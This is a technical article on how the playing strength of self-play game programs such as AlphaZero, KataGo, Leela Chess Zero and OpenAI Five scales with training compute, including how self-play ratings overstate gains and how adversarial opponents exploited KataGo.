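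This is probably because the rule depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Adding or removing a single token can turn a winning position into a losing one, so the network can learn little about a position from others that look like it. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) relates the problem to a class of simple circuits with a fixed number of layers, which can't compute parity efficiently for large inputs. Its argument applies to a restricted model of computation, so it doesn't show that neural networks in general can't learn the rule.

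Chomp shows more clearly that the training data can be at fault. In this game, players take turns removing rectangular blocks from a grid of squares, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. On a 10×11 grid, Kong and colleagues found that AlphaZero chose a correct move only 47% of the time and made a mistake in every one of 60 games. They then trained the same type of network with the same search, but added the solver's best moves as an extra training target. This version played all 60 games without a mistake.

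The network was therefore large enough to play these games perfectly, but it had not learned to do so through self-play. Even the improved program chose correctly in only 83% of 35 positions reached by random moves, so it had learned the positions that arise in its own games better than Chomp as a whole. The same extra target helped much less in Connect Four, where agreement with the solver rose from 78.5% to 85% and every game still contained a mistake.

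### Extending the method to single-player games

In October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, extended the method to two single-player video games. Starpilot is a space shooter, and Craftax is a game of exploration, crafting and combat. The programs learned by trial and error and did not search ahead. To obtain Elo ratings, the researchers had each pair of programs play the same 1,024 levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

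Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute. These gains correspond to exponents of about 0.60 and 0.56, close to those for Connect Four and Pentago. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the training method is entirely different and the Starpilot and Craftax ratings measure how often one program outscores another on the same level.

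The researchers fitted their lines to programs trained with 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations, then tested them on larger training runs, which the earlier board-game studies did not do. At 10^18 operations, the prediction was 41 Elo points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10^19, it was about 80 points too high in both games, enough to turn an expected score of 50% into 61%. Lines fitted to the average game score instead of Elo made much worse predictions, especially in Craftax.

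Growth may have begun to flatten over the last tenfold increase in computing, from 10^18 to 10^19 operations. Programs with the network size that the researchers had predicted would be best gained about 210 Elo in Starpilot but only about 123 in Craftax, roughly half the fitted slope. The Craftax program set a record with a score of 54%, which left plenty of room for improvement. A single tenfold step is too little evidence to distinguish real flattening from an error in the fit or poorly chosen training settings.

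Craftax also had a brief period of inverse scaling. A larger network was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, fell behind at 3 × 10^14, and was ahead again at 10^15. The researchers think the programs first learned to fight enemies, which is easier, and then stopped fighting while they learned to enter a dungeon, which brings larger rewards. In their view, this change required little extra capacity, so the smaller network did better because it could play more of the game with the same compute.

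## Learning curves of large self-play runs in Go and chess

The evidence for Go and chess comes from a few long training runs, because training hundreds of networks on the full-size games, as Jones did on small Hex boards, would cost too much. The results are usually presented as a graph of rating against days of training. Such a graph follows one network size, or a few sizes in succession, so it can flatten while the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute, across all network sizes, is still rising as compute increases.

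Some of the flattening appears only because the time axis is linear, which makes even a log-linear curve bend. A run can also stall for reasons unrelated to the game. Its network may be too small, its learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments at each training step) too high, its self-play searches too short to give the network anything new to learn, or its training data outdated or wrong.

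### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go in 2017 without any human games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it ran 1,600 simulations per move, and its larger network had 40 blocks, or small groups of layers. DeepMind trained this network for 40 days on 29 million games and a smaller 20-block network for three days on 4.9 million. The smaller network took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

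DeepMind reported that the longer run matched AlphaGo Master, an earlier program rated 4,858 Elo, after about 21 days and finished at 5,185. It therefore gained about 330 Elo while its training time nearly doubled, or roughly 350 per doubling. DeepMind changed both network size and training time between the two runs, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

Without search, the finished 40-block network had a rating of only 3,055, about 2,130 points lower than with search. A learning curve measured with search therefore combines improvements in the network's first guesses and in how well they guide the search.

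AlphaZero's gains in chess slowed much earlier. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, 300,000 steps into a 700,000-step run, and finished only about 100 Elo ahead, which works out to roughly 80 Elo per doubling of training steps over the rest of the run. This estimate is crude because frequent draws compress chess ratings, and because the training graph and the final match used different thinking times. DeepMind also cut the learning rate tenfold three times during training, so the curve reflects both the additional games and the lower learning rate.

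### How KataGo made training cheaper

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, showed that the computing needed to reach a given strength depends heavily on the training method. AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, spread over thousands of chips. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, needed 1.4 GPU-years to become slightly stronger than ELF, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs had 1,600 playouts per move.

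To find out which techniques produced the savings, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one technique each time. The last column of the table shows how many times longer each of these runs took to reach the same rating as the full run.

| Technique left out | Elo lost | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | 53 | 1.25 |
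| Layers that summarise the whole board | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |

Mixing search lengths helps because the network's two outputs need different data. The value output gets only one result per game to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output learns from the search at each move, so it benefits from long searches. KataGo therefore searched a quarter of its moves deeply and the rest briefly, and trained only on the deeply searched ones. Predicting who will own each point also helps, because the final territory shows which part of the board the network misjudged, while a loss alone does not.

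Multiplying the six factors gives a speedup of about nine times, well short of fifty. Wu thinks nine is too low because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. Multiplying the factors also means assuming that the techniques don't overlap or reinforce one another.

The table also shows a short stretch of the full run's learning curve. Near the end of the second day, the run gained 190 Elo while its total compute grew by a factor of 1.65, which implies about 260 Elo per doubling.

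### Elo per doubling in KataGo's 2020 run

KataGo's next major run lasted 157 training days between December 2019 and June 2020. KataGo's training history lists the ratings of selected networks at 1,200 visits per move and the amount of self-play data available to each. The run started with a 6-block network and moved to larger ones. It used 28 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 until day 38 and 46 after that, so the compute at each stage is easy to estimate.

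| Training days | Network sizes at start and end | Elo gained | Per doubling of data | Per doubling of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 6 and 10 blocks | 904 | 680 | 740 |
| 1.75 to 7.5 | 10 and 15 | 792 | 690 | 380 |
| 7.5 to 38.5 | 15 and 20 | 781 | 470 | 300 |
| 38.5 to 117 | 20 and 40 | 394 | 380 | 200 |
| 117 to 157 | 40 and 40, with a lower learning rate at the end | 232 | 670 | 500 |

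Until day 117, the gain per doubling of GPU time shrank at every stage. The gain per doubling of data shrank less, because larger networks take more GPU time to produce the same amount of data.

These ratings favour large networks because they compare networks at the same number of visits, and a large network uses more computation per visit. By Wu's formula, the 40-block network needs twice as much computation per position as the 20-block one. KataGo's website estimates that doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 Elo. Subtracting this from the 394 points in the fourth row leaves a gain of roughly 140 to 240 Elo at equal thinking time, or only 75 to 125 Elo per doubling of GPU time.

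The 20-block network continued training after larger networks had taken over the self-play games. It gained about 310 Elo per doubling of data up to day 38.5 and 225 per doubling from then until day 117. The 40-block network, trained on the same data, gained about 320 per doubling between days 47 and 117, and its lead over the 20-block network grew from 60 to 158 Elo. This widening gap would be expected if network size limits strength.

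The smallest networks, however, could still improve by hundreds of points when the run replaced them with larger ones, so the table doesn't show their limits. The developers kept training a 10-block network on the newer games after the switch, and its rating rose from −280 to 300. A 15-block network rose from 512 to 935 in the same way.

### A plateau that ended when the learning rate fell

Between days 117 and 145, the 40-block network gained 3 Elo points, a 30-block network gained 5 and the 20-block network gained 10, even though the data grew by 19%. At the earlier rate, the 40-block network would have gained about 80. Limited network capacity probably didn't cause the slowdown, because it would have held back the smallest network most, and all three stalled at the same time.

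The developers then cut the learning rate of the two larger networks by a factor of 3.5, and later by another factor of 2. Within 12 days, the 40-block network gained 229 points and the 30-block network gained 260. The 20-block network, whose learning rate fell by a factor of 4 in total, gained 106. The same networks became much stronger with only 7% more data, so neither the game nor the size of the larger networks could have caused the plateau.

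A high learning rate helps a network learn quickly, but the large training steps keep its weights jumping around good values. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle but slows further learning, so developers often wait until late in a run to do it. A curve measured at a high learning rate therefore understates how strong the network could become with the same data. KataGo's developers credit its large gains to the lower learning rate, but they were also experimenting with outside data during the last 40 days, and those experiments may have contributed to the stall before the gains.

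The last row of the table is misleading for the same reason, since its 500 Elo per doubling includes improvement that had built up over months. Combining the last two rows gives about 260 Elo per doubling of GPU time, but this compares a 40-block network after its learning-rate cuts with a 20-block network that hadn't yet had any. A fair estimate would need a copy of the day-38.5 network with similar cuts.

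### KataGo's public run to 2026

Volunteers have continued the training on their own computers since November 2020. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimated that KataGo's latest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train by 2022, about 29 times as many as the 2019 run.

Wu, who posts as lightvector in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, told users to extrapolate from the logarithm of the data, because Elo grows logarithmically with learning to a first approximation. KataGo's data has been doubling more slowly during the public run. Including the games from 2020, KataGo had 1.23 billion training positions when the run began, 4.25 billion by April 2024, according to its figures at the time, and 6.53 billion by mid-November 2026. That is 1.8 doublings in the first three and a half years and 0.6 in the next two and a half. Even if each doubling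 still added the same number of Elo points, ratings would have risen less than half as fast per year in the second period. At the mid-November pace, the next doubling would take more than five years.

Larger networks have not always been the better choice. The run switched its self-play games to a 60-block network in January 2022, but Wu had earlier held it back because it wasn't yet strong enough to justify the extra computation. A redesigned 18-block network followed a year later. In a test by the forum user Vargo, with one second per move for each side, it beat a 60-block network 43–7. In a test by PC_Screen, it beat the strongest 40-block network 65–35. These scores correspond to leads of about 315 and 108 Elo, but with so few games the true leads could be anywhere from roughly 200 to 540 and from 40 to 180. The redesign therefore seems to have increased playing strength at least as much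 as a large amount of additional training would have.

A 28-block version followed in May 2024. In July 2026, KataGo's strongest reliably rated network was a 40-block one from the company ZhiziGo. Its label lists 5.94 billion positions of data, the same amount as the project's own latest 28-block network. The ratings again compare networks at equal visits, which favours the larger one, but they show that the 28-block network had not learned everything that could be learned from the available games.

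In late August 2026, KataGo began using transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to play its training games. The developers reported in September that training problems were probably weakening the transformers, and that fixing these problems would bring further gains. By mid-November, KataGo's strongest rated network was an 11-block transformer. Its Go ratings therefore show no sign yet of a limit set by the game, although they all come from matches between KataGo networks, which may inflate the gains.

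### Leela Chess Zero's change of architecture

Volunteers also generate the games for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), which moved to transformers four years before KataGo. Its older convolutional networks passed information between neighbouring squares, so a piece in one corner could affect the analysis of the opposite corner only after seven steps. A transformer can pass information directly between any two squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) compares the ratings of four transformers with that of T78, the project's strongest convolutional network, when all five play without search.

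| Network | Date | Billions of operations per position | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT1 matched T78 with less than half the computation. BT3 was 166 Elo stronger than BT1 and used a quarter less computation. The most important change was a component that adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position, for example by weakening long-range connections when pawns block the board. BT4 then used 1.8 times as much computation as BT3 and gained 91 Elo, or about 104 per doubling. The redesign from BT1 to BT3 therefore gained more Elo than doubling the network's computation did.

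The gain from more games is harder to measure. The best comparison is between T2 and T80, two Leela networks with the same architecture. Lc0 (2024) reports that reinforcement learning made T80 considerably more accurate than T2 on the hardest chess puzzles. But puzzle accuracy can't be converted directly into Elo, so this doesn't show whether more games added more playing strength than the new architecture did.

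Gains measured without search may also shrink when a program searches, because search corrects some of a weaker network's mistakes. Leela's results against Stockfish did improve, from 19 pairs of games lost and 2 won in one championship final to 9 lost and 5 won in the next two finals. A later transformer design added over 100 Elo to the complete engine, and Leela has since won major tournaments against Stockfish.

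### Plateaus in a small chess run

Braun's 2026 chess program seemed to stop improving late in training. Braun tested three networks from that period, each in 100 games at 64 searches per move and 100 at 400. Their ratings were 2,331, 2,335 and 2,347 at 64 searches, and 2,710, 2,714 and 2,658 at 400. Each rating has a margin of error of nearly 60 points, so the small rise at 64 searches and the final drop at 400 could both be due to chance. Neither setting showed a clear gain, which makes it less likely that large improvements were missed because the test search was too short.

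Braun also rated the program 28 times during 9.2 hours of further training. The first 14 ratings averaged 2,374 and the last 14 averaged 2,377. These two halves were too close together to show reliably whether growth had leveled off. They were only about 4.6 hours apart at the end of a 60-hour run, or about a tenth of a doubling of training time. A steady gain of 100 Elo per doubling would have added only 10 points, too few to distinguish from the 3 observed.

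The training system measured progress by the hour and began preparing a larger network when the medium-sized one was gaining less than 4 Elo an hour. At hour 60, a gain of 4 Elo an hour is equivalent to about 170 Elo per doubling of training time, so a network improving at that rate has not plateaued on a logarithmic time axis.

Braun expects further training to add tens of points at most, not hundreds. Chess itself can't explain the plateau, since the program was still about 400 Elo below the strongest Stockfish 13 settings. Braun proposes four changes, each aimed at a different cause, but hasn't yet tested any of them fully:

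- **A much larger network** might have more capacity. In a limited trial, a somewhat larger one caught up with the original but did not clearly pass it.
- **Longer searches during self-play** might provide better moves to learn from. With 600 visits, about the number used late in the run, the search agreed with a 10,000-visit search on the best move in only 72% of positions.
- **Using each position fewer times** would make the training data fresher. The run used each new position about four times. Using it six or eight times made little difference in 90-minute tests, which were too short to show how reuse affects a plateau.
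- **A larger store of past positions** would make the data more varied, but also older. The positions in training were already about two hours old on average.

The last two proposals show why stale data is hard to diagnose. Old games come from weaker versions of the program, but discarding them too quickly leaves the network with a narrow set of recent positions. In Wu's Go experiments, a run that used a long search for every move produced so few games that the network overfitted, learning details of the stored games that did not help in new ones. Doubling the number of stored positions reduced the overfitting.

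An earlier version of Braun's program had a more serious data problem. To save time, it searched the final part of long games only briefly and left those positions out of training. As a result, it failed to learn to finish won games, and about 30% of its games reached the maximum length without a result. A short search estimated the result of each unfinished game, and these unreliable estimates labelled more than a third of the new training positions. Training on the bad labels made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more bad labels. More of the same training could not have fixed this. The program learned to win its endgames again after Braun restored the missing positions, searched unfinished games properly and changed several other settings, though the separate effect of each change is unknown.

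## Self-play ratings tested against outside opponents

Rating a program only against other versions of itself, as KataGo does, is a convenient way to track training because an opponent of similar strength is always available. But these ratings usually rise faster than the program's results against outside opponents, so part of a learning curve's slope may come from the testing method.

### How a chain of small gains outruns real progress

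A project might test each new version of its program against the previous one, convert the score into an Elo lead, and add that lead to the previous version's rating. If the original version defends badly against one kind of attack, the next version can learn to exploit that fault and gain a lead that would partly disappear against a player without the fault. If the version after that does the same to its own predecessor, the project adds the second lead to the first. The ratings therefore count non-transitive gains in full, as if they applied to every opponent.

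Suppose each version scores 60% against the one before, a lead of about 70 Elo. Of those points, 20 come from playing better against any opponent, and 50 come from exploiting faults that only the predecessor has. An outside program that never changes scores 90% against the original version, so it starts 382 Elo ahead. After ten new versions, the internal ratings have risen by 700 points, which puts the latest version 318 points ahead of the outside program, with an expected score of 86%. Its real gain is only 200 points, so it scores 26% against that program.

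If each version used twice the compute of the last, Elo would rise in a straight line on both measures, by 70 points per doubling in self-play and 20 against outside opponents. Inflation can therefore make a curve too steep without bending it, so the curve's shape would not reveal the inflation.

Luck also adds points to self-play ratings. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a 2018 forum thread, the user jlt considered a rule that promotes a new network if it wins at least 55% of 400 games against the current one. A network of equal strength has about a 1 in 39 chance of passing, and its rating then rises by about 35 Elo even though it is no stronger. A project that tested 390 such networks would promote about ten and add at least 350 points to its ratings without improving. Unlucky results don't cancel this out, because the project discards the networks that fail.

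A match between the newest version and a much older one can detect lucky promotions and gains that worked only against one predecessor. Detecting a weakness that all the versions share takes an outside opponent, because neither version in the match has learned to exploit it.

### Measured cases

Leela Zero, a Go program trained by volunteers, regularly played matches against ELF OpenGo's original network, which never changed. In the same thread, the user Uberdude compared these matches with Leela Zero's internal ratings. Between 4 May and 25 August 2018, the internal rating rose by 1,506 points, from 10,730 to 12,236. ELF's lead over the current Leela Zero network shrank from 468 points to 146, so Leela Zero gained only 322 points against ELF. The unchanged ELF network appeared to gain 1,184 points on Leela Zero's scale, because each match placed it relative to an inflated rating.

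Leela Chess Zero shows a similar gap. Laskos (2018) compared two of its test networks with alpha-beta engines in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*. AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* reports tests of many later networks against engines of similar strength and estimates where each would fall on CCRL's independent list. The estimated ratings of single networks have errors of about 20 points relative to each other, so the last row of the table compares the average of four early networks with the average of four late ones.

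| Program | Gain in internal ratings | Gain against outside opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, May to August 2018 | 1,506 | 322 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 10017 to 10028 | 270 | 50 to 60 |
| Leela Chess Zero, networks 41400–41500 to 42500–42700 | 210 | 42 |

The outside gain is about a fifth of the internal gain in all three rows, but this is too little evidence for a general conversion rate. Laskos played only 200 games with each network, so his outside gain could be off by more than 50 points, but it would still be far below 270. Leela Zero's only outside opponent was ELF, and its training data included some of ELF's games, which may have helped it against ELF in particular. In Alsakka's chess tests, which varied search instead of training, the outside gain was about two-fifths of the internal gain.

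Leela Chess Zero's developers acknowledge in the project's FAQ that self-play tends to exaggerate gains. They treat the internal rating as a sign of whether a training run is healthy, not as a true measure of a network's strength.

Games between versions can also understate a gain. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson described a change that let the chess engine Ares detect a certain attack on the king. The new version beat the old one by 28 Elo because it made attacks that the old one missed. But the old version never made such attacks, so the match did not test the new version's better defence. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large. Other developers in the thread replied that self-play more often overestimates gains, since other engines may already defend against the attack. One of them, who tested every change to the engine Andscacs against both its previous version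 and Stockfish, often found that a change helped against one and hurt against the other.

### Anchors, mixed fields and openings

Stockfish's developers use games between versions to decide whether to accept a change, but they measure longer-term progress against a fixed earlier release instead of adding up dozens of separately measured gains. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, the gain over the fixed release is typically smaller than the sum of the individual gains. Changes that pass a test are more likely than others to have been lucky, so their measured gains are too high on average.

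The choice of openings can also bias the results. Developers keep the changes that do well with the openings they test on, and some of these changes do less well with others. A match between a new and an old version therefore tends to show a larger gain when it uses the openings from development. To compare sets of openings fairly, Stockfish developers recommend having the current version play itself with unequal thinking time, for instance 60,000 games with a 30% time difference. In such tests, unbalanced openings gave a better measure of differences in strength than balanced ones.

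A fixed release is still a version of the program under test and may share its weaknesses. Engine developer JoAnn Peeler, posting in *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, therefore uses games between versions to decide whether a feature helps, and games against 10 to 15 other engines to estimate by how much. In *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, Pohl tests development versions of Stockfish alongside the 15 strongest engines, which provides an outside check. Wu's 2019 match against ELF OpenGo served the same purpose for KataGo.

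Ratings from outside opponents still depend on which opponents are included. In the thread that Banks took part in, John Kominek compared Stockfish 15 and Komodo Dragon 3.1 using CCRL games against the same opponents. Stockfish was only 4 Elo ahead overall but performed 31 Elo better in their direct match, apparently because Komodo was better at beating weaker engines. The direct match had only 56 games, so some of the difference may be noise. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos found that Leela Chess Zero, unlike Komodo, often failed to beat weaker engines even from winning positions.

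### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Even a varied set of opponents may include none that exploits a program's worst weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see or change its weights.

The researchers trained their program, the adversary, much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first had it play an early KataGo network. As it started winning, they moved to later networks and then let KataGo search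 longer.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a simple rule to KataGo against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the version with the rule, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% of the compute used for KataGo. The attack also worked without the rule against early passing:

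| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | Too large to measure |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 72% | 164 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. From 4,096 to 10 million visits, more search reduced the adversary's lead slowly, by about 41 Elo per doubling. The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true figure could be between about 30 and 50. Copies of KataGo playing each other gained about 240 Elo per doubling, though over much shorter searches. If the slow trend continued, KataGo would need about 160 million visits per move, which would take more than 16 hours, to win half its games against the adversary.

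### Attempts to make Go programs robust

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 a new network, with only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% with 100,000, using a slightly different version of the attack.

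In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later KataGo networks and tried two others. In one, they repeated a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks used by KataGo and similar programs. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

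| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
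| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first row's attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This was a new type of mistake, but the attack worked less well against longer searches than the ring attacks did.

The arms race produced a version of KataGo that beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game, as long as it used at least a short search. It still had not learned a general defence, because slight changes to the ring or the stones inside it could confuse the program, although Tseng and colleagues judged that they made little difference to a human. Finding new attacks took a lot of compute, however, and the adversaries used 18 times as much as the defence during the arms race. The defence also made search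 more useful against some attacks, including the one whose win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But that adversary had trained mainly against short searches, and the final adversary of the arms race still won 42% of games against a much longer search.

The transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause of the weakness, so KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 is unlikely to remove it on its own. A much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or using methods that train a population of different players, as AlphaStar did for StarCraft II.

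### Average skill and worst-case skill

An Elo rating summarises a program's average performance against the opponents it meets. Suppose a program scores 95% against each of 99 ordinary opponents and 3% against one adversary. Its average is 94%, but its worst-case score is 3%. A trained adversary can show that the worst case is at least this bad, but a failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe, because a better attack may exist.

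These failures are arguably narrow. The adversaries play Go badly and lose to human amateurs, and KataGo still beats the best humans in normal play. As far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited these weaknesses before, although players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019. Elo curves can therefore be a reasonable guide to how extra compute improves play against ordinary opponents, even if they are a poor guide to the worst case.

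A human can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a human professional almost certain to win. So KataGo's superiority over humans depends partly on its opponents not knowing where to attack.

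More ordinary training did not reliably remove the weakness either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the finished adversary did well against the strongest KataGo network of the time and one from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a much earlier network. That early network may have had different weaknesses, since an attack developed against it did not work well on the later ones.

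## Training compute and skill in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are competitive video games in which players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and may direct hundreds of units. These games involve far more decisions than board games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program, made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150.

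OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, did not search ahead during play. Their networks took in what the player could see and chose actions directly, several times a second. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues say in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this avoids a weakness of search, which needs a good model of how the game will unfold. The curves for these games therefore plot skill against training compute alone.

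### OpenAI Five's rating curve

OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters, and a separate copy controlled each hero. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. By the time it beat the world champions in April 2019, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The 770 figure counts only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Playing the training games made up most of the rest.

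OpenAI measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games. As with Elo, the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. But TrueSkill can also rate players from the results of team games, and it records how uncertain each rating is, so a new player's rating moves quickly at first. On OpenAI's scale, random play has a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The same win rate corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points, so one TrueSkill point is worth roughly 29 Elo.

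The version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions had a rating of 254. That is more than 7,000 Elo above random play, or about 31 steps in which each player beats the one below it 80% of the time. Jones's whole range on the 9×9 Hex board was only 2,000 Elo. OpenAI built its scale from 83 reference programs, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so self-play may have inflated the total a lot.

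The rating rose quickly to 200 and much more slowly after that. Berner and colleagues suggest that the early rise was fast because learning to beat bad players consistently is easier. The later part of the curve is hard to interpret because OpenAI kept changing both the program and the game, making more than 20 such changes over ten months by a method it called surgery. When engineers enlarged the network, for example, they set the new weights so that the program would play as before, then let training adjust them. They introduced many new game features gradually, starting with a small share of the training games.

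One of these changes raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Others added items and actions or moved the program to a new version of Dota 2. OpenAI then rated all the old networks on the final version of the game, which put the earlier ones at a disadvantage because they had trained under different rules. The curve bends upwards at around 600 petaflop/s-days, close to the point where the program gained control of a new action and moved to a major game update. Berner and colleagues think the rating method contributed to this bend, so the bend is weak evidence that extra compute had become more valuable.

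### Rerun

After the championship match, OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, from scratch with the final network design and game version. Rerun's training took about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth as much as OpenAI Five's, and it won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five's final version. That win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 670 Elo, although the lead might be smaller against unrelated opponents.

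Rerun reached a higher skill than OpenAI Five with less compute, probably because OpenAI Five spent much of its compute on outdated versions of the game and on experimental settings, while Rerun benefited from what the engineers had learned. OpenAI Five had levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, so neither the game nor the size of the network explains its plateau. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

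Rerun is also better suited to measuring a slope, because its network and batch size did not change. Its compute therefore grew in proportion to its training iterations. Berner and colleagues give its rating at each point where they changed a setting:

| Training iterations | TrueSkill | Gain per doubling of compute | Change at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 to 23,000 | 210 to 232 | 36 | Heroes share more of their rewards |
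| 23,000 to 43,000 | 232 to 245 | 14 | Training looks further ahead for rewards |
| 43,000 to 54,000 | 245 to 258 | 40 | Less encouragement to try random actions |

The gain per doubling fell by more than half and then recovered. The recovery followed a change in settings, much as KataGo's plateau ended when its developers cut the learning rate, so the dip in the middle row probably doesn't reflect a limit of the game. With only four ratings and a new setting in each period, the data can't show whether the trend is straight or curved. The ratings also come from a single large network, and a single run's rating can rise much faster than the compute frontier while the run is catching up with it.

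### Larger batches and the cost of speed

The compute needed to reach a given rating also depends on how quickly developers want the result. In each update, the network learns from a batch of recent experience. A larger batch makes the direction of the update more reliable but requires more machines to play games and process the data.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in small training runs. With a batch eight times the baseline size, which is the size Rerun used, the program reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster. It used eight times as many machines for about 40% of the time, so it needed about 3.2 times as much compute. They estimate that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. They suspect it would have taken even longer, because larger batches seemed to help more at higher ratings. The tests covered only early training,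 and OpenAI did not tune the learning rate separately for each batch size.

Learning speed also depended on data quality. Using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve it, and using data only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning considerably. Two runs with equal compute could therefore end up with very different ratings.

### Results against human players

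Matches against professional teams provide a check from outside the self-play scale:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's results |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese players | 2 losses |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 wins |

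The program clearly improved, but these results can't show how fast. The teams differed in strength, the rules changed between matches, and when a program wins every game, the size of its lead can't be measured. Twelve straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as about 78%.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, and the program won 99.0% of the rest.

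OpenAI Five played a restricted form of Dota 2, with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. It bought items according to hand-written rules. It received the state of the game as data, which gave it at once the information that a human has to click around the screen to find. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the typical human's 250.

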